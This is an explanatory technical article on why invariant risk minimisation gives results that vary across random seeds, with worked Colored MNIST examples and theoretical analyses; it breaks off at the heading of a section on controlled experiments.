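# Why invariant risk minimisation gives unstable results across random seeds, and what multi-seed domain-generalisation benchmarks found

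## What invariant risk minimisation is and how its results are measured

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method for training a machine-learning model on data from several sources so that it also works on data from a source not used in training. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced it with a thought experiment about telling cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A neural network can therefore score well by separating green landscapes from beige ones, but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach. The usual test does not detect this failure, because the test photographs come from the same pastures and deserts as the training ones.

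IRM was meant to stop a model from relying on the background in this way. Its accuracy often varies a good deal between training runs, and *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) found no clear gain over ordinary training on its benchmark.

A domain, or environment, is one source of data for a task, such as one hospital or one country's photographs, with its own distribution of inputs and labels. Domain generalisation means training on several domains to predict well on another whose data were unavailable during training. Arjovsky's (2019) doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a translation system trained on United Nations documents. Ordinary users' requests differ from those documents in having more colloquial wording and sentences of other lengths. No method can generalise to such data without some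 assumption about what they share with the training data, because nothing learned in training would apply to unrelated data.

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the examples from all domains and minimises the average error over the pool. Pooling discards information about how correlations differ between domains. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand in green pasture, and 90% in another's. The link between cows and grass is strong in both, but its strength varies, which is a sign that the background is a spurious feature, one whose relation to the label changes from domain to domain. IRM keeps the domains separate during training so that it can use this variation.

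### From a constraint to a penalty

IRM splits a predictor into two parts. A representation $\Phi$ turns an input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction. Write $R^e(f)$ for the risk of a predictor $f$ in domain $e$, meaning its average loss there, and $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ for the set of training domains. The IRM problem is then

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}.$$

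The sum of risks is what ERM minimises when the domains are of equal size. IRM adds the constraint that, in each training domain, no other classifier $\bar w$ on top of $\Phi$ may have a lower risk than $w$. If $\Phi$ keeps the background of the photographs, grass is stronger evidence for a cow in one country than in the other, so the best classifier differs between them and the constraint fails. If $\Phi$ keeps only the shape of the animal, one classifier can be best in both. For the common loss functions, the constraint is equivalent to requiring that inputs with the same features have the same expected label in all domains. A representation that discards everything can also meet this condition, so IRM must minimise the sum of risks as well.

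This problem is hard to solve directly because it has two levels. The outer optimisation searches over $\Phi$, and for each candidate, an inner optimisation has to find the best classifier in every domain to check whether the constraint holds. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the constraint with a penalty that standard gradient descent can reduce along with the risks.

Their most obvious candidate, the squared distance between $w$ and the best classifier of each domain, behaves badly. In a linear example with one stable and one spurious feature, they scaled the spurious feature by a number $c$, so that $c=0$ gives the invariant solution. As $c$ approaches zero, the best classifier compensates with an ever larger coefficient, and the penalty jumps at exactly the point that training should reach. They measured instead how far $w$ is from satisfying the condition for a minimum, which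 gives a smooth penalty. One loophole remained. Shrinking the features and enlarging the classifier by the same factor leaves every prediction unchanged but sends the penalty towards zero. Fixing the classifier closes it, and for linear classifiers they showed that a single number, 1.0, is enough. The result is IRMv1, the version that nearly all experiments use:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

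Here $\Phi$ is now the whole predictor, and the scalar $w$, fixed at 1.0, multiplies its output. The gradient $\nabla_{w|w=1.0}$ is the rate at which the risk in domain $e$ would change if all the outputs were scaled up slightly. When it is zero and the loss is convex, no rescaling would lower the risk in that domain. The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much the squared gradients count relative to the ordinary training loss, and setting $\lambda=0$ gives ERM.

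A zero gradient is a weaker requirement than the original constraint, because it compares the classifier only with rescaled copies of itself. The penalised loss is also non-convex, and Arjovsky and colleagues warned that the outcome is sensitive to initialisation. IRMv1 can therefore reach different solutions in different runs.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020) introduced V-REx, a method closely related to IRMv1. V-REx penalises the variance of the domains' risks by minimising $\sum_e R^e(\Phi)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(\{R^e(\Phi)\})$. The weight $\beta$ plays the same role as $\lambda$ in IRMv1. Setting it to zero gives ERM, and a very large value makes equal risks almost the only goal.

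### Colored MNIST

The standard test problem for these methods is Colored MNIST. Arjovsky and colleagues built it in four steps from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits.

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25 to obtain the final label.
3. Choose a colour code equal to the final label, then flip the code with a probability that depends on the domain: 0.2 in the first training domain, 0.1 in the second, and 0.9 in the test domain.
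4. Colour the image red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

A model could follow either of two simple rules here. A colour-only rule predicts 1 for red and 0 for green, and is right when the colour code matches the final label. A digit-only rule predicts the preliminary label, and is right unless step 2 flipped that label, which happens with the same probability in every domain.

| Domain | Colour disagrees with label | Colour-only rule | Digit-only rule |
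|---|---|---|---|
| First training domain | 0.2 | 80% | 75% |
| Second training domain | 0.1 | 90% | 75% |
| Test domain | 0.9 | 10% | 75% |

The colour rule averages 85% accuracy over the two training domains, ten points more than the digit rule, so ERM relies on colour. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, worked this out exactly for a simplified version in which each image is two bits, one for the digit class and one for the colour. The ERM solution uses both bits, but its predicted class always follows the colour, and it is wrong 90% of the time at test. Its squared test loss is 0.985, compared with 0.375 for the digit-only solution and 0.5 for a model that always outputs zero.

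The IRMv1 penalty can be computed by hand for the two-bit version. If the label $Y$, the digit bit $X_1$ and the colour bit $X_2$ are coded as $+1$ or $-1$, and the loss is half the squared error, then the gradient with respect to the scalar is the average of $\Phi(\Phi-Y)$. For the digit predictor $0.5X_1$, this is $0.25-0.5\times0.5=0$ in both training domains, so the penalty is zero. For the colour predictor $0.7X_2$, it is $0.49-0.7\times0.8=-0.07$ where colour is right 90% of the time, and $0.49-0.7\times0.6=+0.07$ where it is right 80% of the time. Larger outputs would reduce the loss in the first domain and smaller outputs would reduce it in the second, so no single scale minimises the loss in both.

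But the colour predictor's penalty is small. Its squared gradients add up to only 0.0098, while the summed risks are 0.51 for the colour predictor and 0.75 for the digit predictor. The digit predictor therefore has the lower total loss only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 24.5. Users of IRMv1 have to find a suitable penalty weight, and choosing it by the ordinary training loss alone would favour the wrong predictor.

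### What changes when a run is repeated

A seed is the number from which the software generates a run's random choices. These include:

- the initial weights of the network;
- the order in which training visits the examples, and their grouping into batches;
- random alterations of the images, such as crops and flips;
- dropout, the random switching-off of units during training;
- the split of the data into parts for training, validation and testing.

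The seed does not control all of these in every experiment. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) calls a learning procedure stable if, with the training data held fixed, its predictions for the same inputs vary little across seeds. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz draw new data splits for each seed, so the variation in their results also includes the effect of the split.

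In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that extremely small changes to the weights early in training reliably sent otherwise identical runs towards distinct minima of the loss. The same changes had much less effect later in training. Networks at distinct minima can still have similar accuracy. Picard (2021), cited in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), measured a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points across 50 seeds of a standard image classifier on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The 2026 paper itself reports a standard deviation of 28.8 points over ten seeds for certified robustness, which concerns provable resistance to small changes in the input. Networks with nearly the same accuracy on familiar test data can therefore differ widely in other properties, and accuracy in an unseen domain may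 be one of them.

Hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate and $\lambda$, add more randomness. Researchers commonly choose them by random search, which means training a model with each of several randomly drawn combinations and keeping the best combination. To repeat an experiment, they can either retrain that combination under new seeds or repeat the whole search, drawing new combinations each time and possibly ending with a different $\lambda$. With 20 combinations and three repetitions, the first method takes about 23 training runs, including the initial search, and the second takes 60.

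*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured how much hyperparameter search and other sources of randomness change results on five ordinary tasks, including image classification and language understanding. It varied one source at a time, using 200 seeds for each source within training and 20 independent searches for each search method. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Initial weights generally caused less than half as much, and hyperparameter search caused on average about as much as initial weights. In all five tasks the training and test data came from the same distribution, so these proportions may not carry over to IRM. The search probably matters more for IRM, because one extra hyperparameter decides whether the model follows the colour or the digit.

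### Standard deviation and standard error

Suppose three runs of a method reach 60%, 66% and 72% accuracy, so the mean is 66%. The deviations from the mean are $-6$, $0$ and $+6$ points. Their squares add up to 72, and dividing by two (one less than the number of runs) gives a variance of 36. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 6 points, and describes how far single runs scatter. The standard error is the uncertainty of the mean. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here $6/\sqrt3$, or about 3.5 points. More runs shrink the standard error but not the standard deviation, and the standard deviation matters to anyone who is going to train one model and use it.

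Three runs also give only a rough estimate of how much results vary. In this example, a fourth run at 40% would raise the standard deviation from 6 to almost 14 points. A method that occasionally finds a bad solution can easily look stable over three runs.

Papers use the ± sign for both the standard deviation and the standard error. In the original Colored MNIST experiment, Arjovsky and colleagues reported test accuracies of 66.9 ± 2.5% for IRM and 17.1 ± 0.6% for ERM, where the number after ± is the standard deviation over ten runs. The standard error for IRM would be about 0.8 percentage points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report the standard error over three repetitions, which must be multiplied by $\sqrt3$, roughly 1.7, to get the standard deviation.

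The same arithmetic shows how large a difference between two methods must be to be statistically significant. If each has a standard deviation of 6 points over three runs, the usual one-sided test at the 5% level requires a gap of $1.645\sqrt{(36+36)/3}$, or about 8 points. With so few runs, the threshold should be even higher, because the test treats the standard deviations as known rather than estimated from the runs.

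All of this assumes that the runs are independent, and reruns with fixed hyperparameters are not. They share whatever luck the single search had. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between the results of $k$ such reruns and $V$ their variance, Bouthillier and colleagues give the variance of the mean as

$$\frac{V}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V.$$

The first term vanishes as $k$ grows, but the second approaches $\rho V$. If $V=36$ and $\rho=0.5$, for example, the mean of a hundred reruns has an uncertainty of 4.3 points, compared with 0.6 for a hundred independent repetitions with the same variance. In their experiments, reruns that changed only the initial weights never gave a more precise mean than about two full repetitions would have, however many reruns they averaged. A hundred full repetitions took 1,070 hours of computing, compared with 21 for a hundred reruns.

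In the preprint of their benchmark paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) asked whether one method might beat another merely because its random hyperparameter search happened to go well. For that reason, they repeated their entire study three times, with new hyperparameters, initial weights and data splits each time.

### Choosing hyperparameters without the test domain

A search also needs a rule for choosing the best combination. Ordinary machine learning uses held-out examples from the same distribution as the test data, but domain generalisation by definition has none. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules. Source validation chooses the hyperparameters with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains. Leave-one-domain-out validation leaves out each training domain in turn, trains on the others, and chooses the hyperparameters with the highest average accuracy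 on the domains left out. Oracle selection chooses them by accuracy on labelled data from the test domain, which would not be available in real use.

On Colored MNIST, the choice of model-selection rule can determine the result regardless of the training method. Under source validation, a classifier that uses only colour scores 85% and one that uses only the digit scores 75%, so a search that found a good value of $\lambda$ would tend to discard it. Leave-one-domain-out validation gives the same ranking. It also trains each trial model on only one of the two training domains, so the penalty has no variation between domains to act on. Oracle selection reverses the ranking, with 75% for the digit classifier and 10% for the colour classifier.

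## Mathematical analysis: why different runs can reach different solutions

Arjovsky and colleagues' warning about initialisation follows from the shape of the set of predictors that satisfy the invariance condition. With a linear predictor and squared error, ordinary training is a convex problem, and every run that converges gives the same predictions on the training data. IRMv1 is non-convex even in this setting, so neural networks are not the only source of its sensitivity to initialisation. Finite samples, small batches and overfitting cause further problems. Some of these problems make runs differ, while others lead every run to the same wrong answer, which repeating the experiment would not reveal.

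### Ellipsoids that meet in separate places

A linear predictor multiplies the input $x$ by a vector of weights $v$. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that such a predictor satisfies the IRM constraint, for some linear representation, exactly when $v\cdot\nabla R^e(v)=0$ in every training domain. The IRMv1 penalty measures how far a predictor is from meeting this scalar condition.

For half the squared error, write $\Sigma_e$ for the average of $xx^\top$ in domain $e$ and $c_e$ for the average of $xy$. The gradient of the risk is $\Sigma_e v-c_e$, and the condition becomes

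$$v^\top\Sigma_e v-v^\top c_e=0.$$

The solutions of this quadratic equation form an ellipsoid that always passes through the origin and that domain's least-squares solution, $\Sigma_e^{-1}c_e$. An invariant predictor has to lie on the ellipsoids of all the training domains. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrated that their intersection can consist of several disconnected pieces. One piece contains $v=0$, the predictor that outputs zero for every input.

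The IRMv1 penalty is zero on each piece and positive in between, so a large $\lambda$ raises a ridge between them. The simplest case to compute is a predictor $wX_1$ that uses only the digit bit $X_1$ of Colored MNIST, which agrees with the label 75% of the time. Over the two training domains, the risks sum to $w^2-w+1$, and the gradient with respect to the fixed scalar is $w^2-0.5w$ in each. The total loss is therefore

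$$J(w)=0.75+(w-0.5)^2\,(1+2\lambda w^2).$$

With $\lambda=0$, the only minimum is the digit predictor, $w=0.5$. Setting the derivative to zero shows that a second minimum appears close to $w=0$ once $\lambda$ exceeds 16. At $\lambda=1000$, the loss is 0.75 at $w=0.5$, about 1.00 near zero, and 8.6 halfway between them. Gradient descent with small steps converges to the digit predictor when it starts at $w=0.3$, but to almost zero when it starts at $w=0.2$.

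The zero predictor is not the global minimum, because its sum of risks is 1.00 and another solution's is 0.75, but gradient descent follows only the local slope and can still converge to it. A newly initialised network usually has small outputs, so it starts on the zero predictor's side of the ridge. This is probably one reason the original Colored MNIST code keeps $\lambda$ at 1 for the first 50 to 250 steps before raising it to a value between 100 and one million.

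*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) follows gradient descent on a problem small enough to plot. The label and both features are angles. In both training domains, the invariant feature equals the label with probability 0.75 and is otherwise random. The spurious feature equals the label with probability 0.8 in one domain and always in the other. The two domains' ellipses cross at four points: the invariant predictor, the zero predictor, and two predictors that also use the spurious feature. One of the last two has a lower training loss than the invariant predictor.

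Huh and Baidya ran full-batch gradient descent with a penalty weight of 50,000 from several starting points, so only the initial weights differed between runs. The runs ended at different solutions, and most missed the invariant one. They then relaxed the constraint, requiring only that the two domains' gradients be equal, not that both be zero. Some runs passed close to the invariant solutions, but all ended at the same non-invariant predictor.

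The zero predictor also appeared in their image experiments. With one fixed hyperparameter setting, IRMv1 on Colored MNIST had a loss of 0.69 ± 0.00 in both training and test domains, where ± is the standard deviation. This is $\ln 2$, the logistic loss of a model that outputs zero. However, IRMv1's test accuracy was 23 ± 16%, probably because accuracy depends only on the sign of the output. When all outputs are close to zero, tiny differences between runs decide the predicted classes, so accuracy can vary widely while the loss stays the same.

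### Four solutions in the two-bit example

Kamath and colleagues used their two-bit version of Colored MNIST to show that the best solution of the practical objective can be wrong. They describe a domain by the probability that the digit bit $X_1$ disagrees with the label and the probability that the colour bit $X_2$ does. The original training domains are (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2). In their counterexample, the training domains are (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25), so the digit predicts the label better than the colour does even during training. The test domain is (0.1, 0.9).

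They considered odd predictors, whose output changes sign when both bits do. With two bits, these all have the form $w_1X_1+w_2X_2$. Let $a=1-2\times0.1=0.8$ be the average product of the digit bit and the label, and let $b_e$ be the same average for colour, which is 0.6 in one training domain and 0.5 in the other. The ellipse for domain $e$ is

$$w_1^2+w_2^2+2ab_e\,w_1w_2=a\,w_1+b_e\,w_2.$$

Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, showed Kamath and colleagues how to solve this by hand. Subtracting one domain's equation from the other leaves $2a\,w_1w_2=w_2$. If $w_2=0$, then $w_1$ is either 0 or $a$. Otherwise $w_1=1/(2a)=0.625$, and substituting this back gives

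$$w_2=\pm\sqrt{\tfrac12-\tfrac{1}{4a^2}}\approx\pm0.331.$$

The table compares these four predictors with ERM. Losses are half the squared error, computed from the weights.

| Predictor | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Loss at (0.1, 0.2) | Loss at (0.1, 0.25) | Test loss at (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Digit only | 0.8 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Digit plus colour | 0.625 | 0.331 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
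| Digit minus colour | 0.625 | −0.331 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| ERM | 0.692 | 0.246 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

Of the four predictors that satisfy the scalar condition, the one that uses both digit and colour has the lowest training loss. It gives colour more weight than ERM does, and its test loss of 0.38 is higher than ERM's and more than twice that of the digit-only predictor. Kamath and colleagues report a test loss of 0.28 for ERM, whereas their ERM weights give 0.30, but the ranking is the same with either value.

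Only the zero and digit-only predictors are truly invariant, meaning the average label for a given output is the same in every domain. The digit-plus-colour predictor outputs 0.29 when the digit bit is $+1$ and the colour bit is $-1$. The average label for those inputs is 0.38 in one training domain and 0.50 in the other, so the output is too small in both. When the bits agree, the output is slightly too large. The scalar condition tests only whether rescaling all outputs together would reduce the loss, and the two errors cancel in that test.

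The objective itself causes this failure. Kamath and colleagues located the global minimum by listing the odd stationary points, because ordinary optimisers sometimes stop at local minima. As $\lambda$ grows from zero, the global minimum moves smoothly from ERM to digit plus colour, so a perfect optimiser with unlimited data would return that wrong predictor every time. Real runs can differ because the objective is non-convex, and at a large $\lambda$ a run that starts near any of the four points can get stuck there. A run that stops at digit only has minimised the objective less well than one that reaches digit plus colour, but it does better on the test domain.

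These differences may not show up in accuracy. The digit has the larger weight in every predictor except the zero predictor, so these predictors all choose the same classes and are right 90% of the time in every domain. Their test losses do differ, which is why Huh and Baidya recommended reporting test loss along with accuracy.

More training domains would not remove the extra solutions. The formulas for $w_1$ and $w_2$ do not contain $b_e$, so the ellipse of any further domain with the same digit noise passes through the same four points. The digit-plus-colour solution still has the lowest training loss unless colour disagrees with the label in at least about 29% of cases, averaged over the training domains.

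The two mixed solutions exist only when $a^2>1/2$, meaning the digit disagrees with the label less than 14.6% or more than 85.4% of the time. In the original Colored MNIST it disagrees 25% of the time, so only the zero and digit-only solutions exist. Under squared loss, the standard test problem therefore doesn't have this bias, though a run can still end at the zero solution.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a similar case with training domains (0.1, 0.11) and (0.1, 0.4). The digit-only and digit-plus-colour predictors both have zero penalty there, but their summed training risks are 0.36 and 0.34 respectively, so no choice of $\lambda$ can make the digit-only predictor the minimum. Chen and colleagues also found that the gradients of the training loss and the penalty often conflict. On a modified Colored MNIST, good results usually required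 exhaustive tuning of $\lambda$ and the number of training passes before the penalty starts. Repeating a random search over these settings can therefore give a different result, even if the seed has little effect at any one setting.

Solving the original IRM problem exactly would remove the two mixed solutions, but IRM could still choose the wrong predictor among those that are truly invariant. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, two predictors are invariant across all domains. One has a loss of 0.47 everywhere. The other has a loss of $0.47+0.09\,\theta$, where $\theta$ varies between domains from $-1/6$ to $1/3$. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training domains, IRM selects the predictor whose loss varies, which does no better than outputting zero in the worst domains. With unlimited data, IRM would again make the same mistake every time. If $\theta$ were close to zero in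 training, however, the two losses would be almost equal, and IRM's choice could depend on the random sample.

### What a finite sample does to invariance

The calculations so far use exact probabilities. A real dataset has a limited number of images, and the share of flipped labels differs slightly between domains by chance, so a predictor that is invariant for the true distributions is no longer exactly invariant on the data. Kamath and colleagues concluded that there is then extremely likely to be no exactly invariant predictor. The zero predictor still always satisfies the scalar condition, because every ellipsoid passes through the origin.

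They illustrated this with three training domains, (0.25, 0.1), (0.25, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.3). With these values, the scalar condition selects the digit predictor. When they imitated sampling noise by changing the values slightly, to (0.245, 0.105), (0.255, 0.195) and (0.251, 0.302), it selected the zero predictor instead. Each domain gives an ellipse in a plane, and three curves that meet at one point generally no longer do so after a small disturbance. With only two domains, the ellipses would still cross, but at a slightly different point, where the predictor gives colour a small weight.

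IRMv1 does not require exact invariance, so its result depends on $\lambda$. In the disturbed domains, the digit predictor $0.5X_1$ has gradients of $-0.005$, $+0.005$ and $+0.001$, whose squares sum to 0.000051. The digit predictor's summed risk is 1.126, compared with 1.5 for the zero predictor. The zero predictor therefore has the lower total loss once $\lambda$ exceeds about 7,300. Adjusting the digit predictor's weights raises this threshold somewhat but does not remove it. Kamath and colleagues found that the exact and disturbed domains gave similar results for small $\lambda$, but as $\lambda$ increased, the solution for the disturbed domains changed abruptly to zero.

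The threshold lies well inside the range of 100 to one million from which the original search draws $\lambda$. A larger accidental difference between domains in the sample lowers the threshold, so if each seed draws a new data split, the same $\lambda$ can be below it in one run and above it in the next. If the split stays fixed, sampling noise shifts all the runs in the same way. With $\lambda$ fixed, more data bring the solution closer to the one for the true distributions. If $\lambda$ increases with the amount of data, more data help only if $\lambda$ does not grow too fast, because raising it on a fixed dataset probably leads back to the collapse.

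### The penalty on small batches

In the original Colored MNIST experiment, every training step uses the whole training set. Larger experiments estimate the gradients from small random batches, and squaring such an estimate overstates the penalty on average.

Let $g$ be the gradient with respect to the fixed scalar for one example, with mean $G$ and variance $\sigma^2$ over a domain. The true penalty is $G^2$. The average $\hat g$ over a batch of $b$ independent examples has mean $G$ and variance $\sigma^2/b$. The mean of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance, so

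$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g^2]=G^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{b}.$$

For the digit predictor $0.5X_1$ on the original Colored MNIST, $g$ is $-0.25$ for the 75% of examples whose digit agrees with the label and $+0.75$ for the rest, so its mean is $G=0$ and its variance is $\sigma^2=0.1875$. The true penalty is therefore zero, but the expected estimate from 32 examples per domain, summed over the two training domains, is $2\times0.1875/32$, or about 0.012. This is more than the colour predictor $0.7X_2$'s true penalty of 0.0098, although the colour predictor's expected estimate is also higher, at 0.025.

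The zero predictor has $g=0$ for every example, so its estimate contains no such error. The bias therefore pushes the model towards small outputs. At $\lambda=1000$, it adds almost 12 to the loss of the digit predictor, whose summed risk is only 0.25 lower than the zero predictor's. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) proves that the average squared gradient of single examples is never smaller than the square of their average gradient. This is the case $b=1$, where the bias equals the whole variance.

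Arjovsky and colleagues avoided the bias by multiplying gradients from two independent batches, which makes the expected product $\mathbb{E}[\hat g_1]\,\mathbb{E}[\hat g_2]=G^2$. Their sample code splits each domain's examples into two halves and multiplies the halves' average gradients.

The product is still noisy. If each average has variance $s^2$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_1\hat g_2)=s^4+2G^2s^2.$$

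For an invariant predictor, $G$ is zero and the product of the two half-batch gradients has standard deviation $s^2$. Splitting 32 examples into halves of 16 gives $s^2=0.1875/16$, or about 0.012, in each domain. This is larger than the colour predictor's true penalty summed over both domains. The estimate is negative in roughly half of the steps, although the true penalty never is. In such a step, gradient descent can reduce the loss by making the two half-batch gradients larger in opposite directions, which does not make the predictor more invariant.

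Multiplying by $\lambda=1000$ raises the standard deviation to about 12 per domain, while the risk in each domain is below 1. Much of this noise averages out over many steps, especially with a low learning rate. But the seed determines which examples share a batch, so two runs with identical initial weights get different noise. If they are close to a ridge between two solutions, they may end on different sides of it. The squared estimate is also noisy, and its bias towards zero affects every run.

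### When a large network fits every training label

A large network can fit the flipped labels in Colored MNIST by memorising individual images, which the two-bit predictors cannot do. If its output $\Phi$ equals the label $Y$ on every training example, each example's gradient under squared loss, $\Phi(\Phi-Y)$, is zero. The penalty is then zero whether the network relies on digits, colours or memorised details. Under logistic loss the gradient never reaches exactly zero, but its magnitude is only 0.00045 when the output has the correct sign and a magnitude of 10.

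Yoshida and Slavakis proved a more general version for networks that fit the training data closely but not perfectly. Suppose the summed training risk is at most $\delta$. Let $r(w)$ be the risk in one domain when the scalar $w$ multiplies the network's output, and let $L$ be the largest rate at which the slope of $r$ can change. A step of length $|r'(1)|/L$ downhill from $w=1$ lowers the risk by at least $r'(1)^2/(2L)$. Risk cannot be negative, so this reduction cannot exceed the risk at the start, and

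$$r'(1)^2\le 2L\,r(1)\le 2L\delta.$$

If the network outputs $\pm1$ and the loss is half the squared error, then $L=1$. A training risk of 0.001 in a domain then limits that domain's penalty to at most 0.002, whatever features the network uses. Yoshida and Slavakis concluded that the penalty gives little protection against spurious features when the training domains are so similar that those features are enough for a low loss.

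Once the penalty and its gradient have almost vanished, IRMv1 is effectively ERM, and its results should vary about as much as ERM's. The penalty can still matter earlier in training. A model trained with a high $\lambda$ from the start may collapse to zero before it fits the labels, while one trained with a low $\lambda$ may fit them first. The vanishing penalty explains why IRM can fail to improve on ERM, but does not by itself explain why IRM's results would vary more.

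Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) showed in *Malign Overfitting* that fitting all the training data can rule out invariance for any training method, whatever its penalty. They studied linear classifiers with more input dimensions than training examples. The inputs contain a core signal, which has the same relation to the label in every domain, and a spurious signal, whose relation to the label varies by domain. They proved that in some versions of this problem, whatever the training method, a classifier that is learned from the training data and separates them by a given margin has, with at least 99% probability, an error of at least one half in some domain. In the same problem, a two-stage procedure that does not require separating the data achieves an error as low as desired.

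Invariant classifiers that separate the data exist in this problem, but they are hard to find. Because there are so many dimensions, any part of a learned classifier that is not a combination of the training examples contains almost none of the core signal or the spurious signal. The combinations that separate the data with the required margin contain at least as much of the spurious signal as of the core signal. When the spurious relation reverses, the spurious signal cancels or outweighs the core signal.

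The proof allows randomised training and holds for any seed, so it implies that repeated runs will all fail, whether or not they differ. The result is narrower than the title suggests, because it covers linear classifiers and shows only that bad cases exist. When the two domains have equally many examples and the required margin is small, the proof also requires the core signal to be sufficiently weaker than the spurious one.

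### Too few domains

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) assumed unlimited data from each training domain, which removes sampling noise. In their model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The invariant features are normally distributed with mean $y\mu_c$ in every domain. The $d_e$ spurious features are normally distributed with mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ change with the domain. The input is an invertible function of all the features.

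If that function is linear, the answer depends on the number of training domains $E$. When $E>d_e$, every useful predictor that satisfies the IRM constraint ignores the spurious features, except in degenerate cases. When $E\le d_e$ and the domain means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some predictor satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features, and has a lower training risk than the best invariant predictor. A problem with 100 spurious features would need at least 101 training domains to rule out such predictors.

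The proof constructs such a predictor. For $E=d_e$ there is a direction $p$ of length one along which the mean of the spurious features is the same multiple $\tilde\mu$ of their variance in every training domain, so that $p\cdot\mu_e=\sigma_e^2\tilde\mu$. The best coefficient for a normally distributed feature of this kind is twice its mean divided by its variance, which here is $2\tilde\mu$ in every domain. The feature passes the IRM test because the best classifier stays the same even though the feature's distribution changes between domains. Each new domain adds an equation that $p$ must satisfy, and once there are more domains than spurious features, there is generally no such direction.

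The spurious part does not have to be small either. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that when $E\le d_e$, a predictor using only spurious features can satisfy the constraint and make fewer errors than the best invariant predictor in every training domain where the spurious signal is strong enough.

Arjovsky and colleagues had earlier shown that, in the linear case, roughly $d-r+d/r$ sufficiently varied domains are enough, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $r$ the rank of the representation. With 20 dimensions and rank 10, this comes to 12 domains. They called the result pessimistic because two domains were often enough in their experiments. They explained that in some problems, no representation containing spurious features can satisfy the invariance condition across even two domains. The original Colored MNIST fits this description, since it has one spurious feature and two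 training domains. IRMv1 fails on the counterexample with 10% digit noise, which also has one spurious feature and two domains, but whose binary features do not fit the normal distributions that Rosenfeld and colleagues assume.

For non-linear functions, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere. It surrounds the mean of each training domain with a ball large enough to contain nearly all the data. Inside the balls it equals the best invariant predictor, and outside them it equals ERM. The share of training examples outside the balls is at most about

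$$p_\epsilon=\exp\!\big(-d_e\min\{\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2\}/8\big),$$

where $\epsilon>1$ sets the size of the balls. With $d_e=100$ and $\epsilon=2$, this is fewer than four examples in a million. The penalty shrinks with $p_\epsilon^2$, so the predictor looks almost perfectly invariant. In a test domain whose mean is far enough from all the training means, nearly all inputs fall outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the spurious correlations are also reversed strongly enough, its error exceeds 97.5%, less a small correction.

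The theorem proves that this predictor exists and scores well on the IRMv1 objective, but not that gradient descent finds it. To learn it, a network would need to change its behaviour sharply where it has almost no data. Kamath and colleagues objected that the example depends on domains that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them.

Both theorems concern the objective itself, and the failures they predict don't depend on randomness. The non-linear theorem still allows results to vary between runs. If a good and a bad predictor have almost the same value of the training objective, the initial weights or the order of the batches may determine which one a run finds.

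### Which mechanisms would make repeated runs differ

The table lists what each mechanism predicts for the two kinds of repetition.

| Mechanism | New seed, same hyperparameters | New hyperparameter search |
|---|---|---|
| Separate solutions of the constraint | Initial weights can lead to different solutions | $\lambda$ and its schedule change which solutions runs reach |
| Chance differences between domains | Variation if the seed redraws the data split | Collapse to zero when $\lambda$ crosses a threshold |
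| Noisy penalty on small batches | Variation through the order of examples | Noise grows with $\lambda$ and shrinks with batch size |
| Bias of the scalar condition | Same wrong answer | Reliance on colour changes smoothly with $\lambda$ |
| Vanishing penalty in a large network | About the variation of ERM | Depends on whether the settings allow a close fit |
| Too few training domains | Same wrong answer | Same wrong answer if the penalty is strong |

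Separate solutions also affect how to interpret the standard deviation. Suppose that on Colored MNIST a fraction $q$ of runs collapses to zero and scores 50%, while the rest reach the digit predictor and score 75%. The standard deviation is then $25\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ points. For $q=0.2$, the mean is 70% and the standard deviation is 10 points, although every run scores either 50% or 75%. With three runs, the probability that none collapses is $0.8^3$, or 51%, in which case the scores show no variation. With ten runs, that probability is still 11%.

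## Controlled experiments: how much results vary on small test problems

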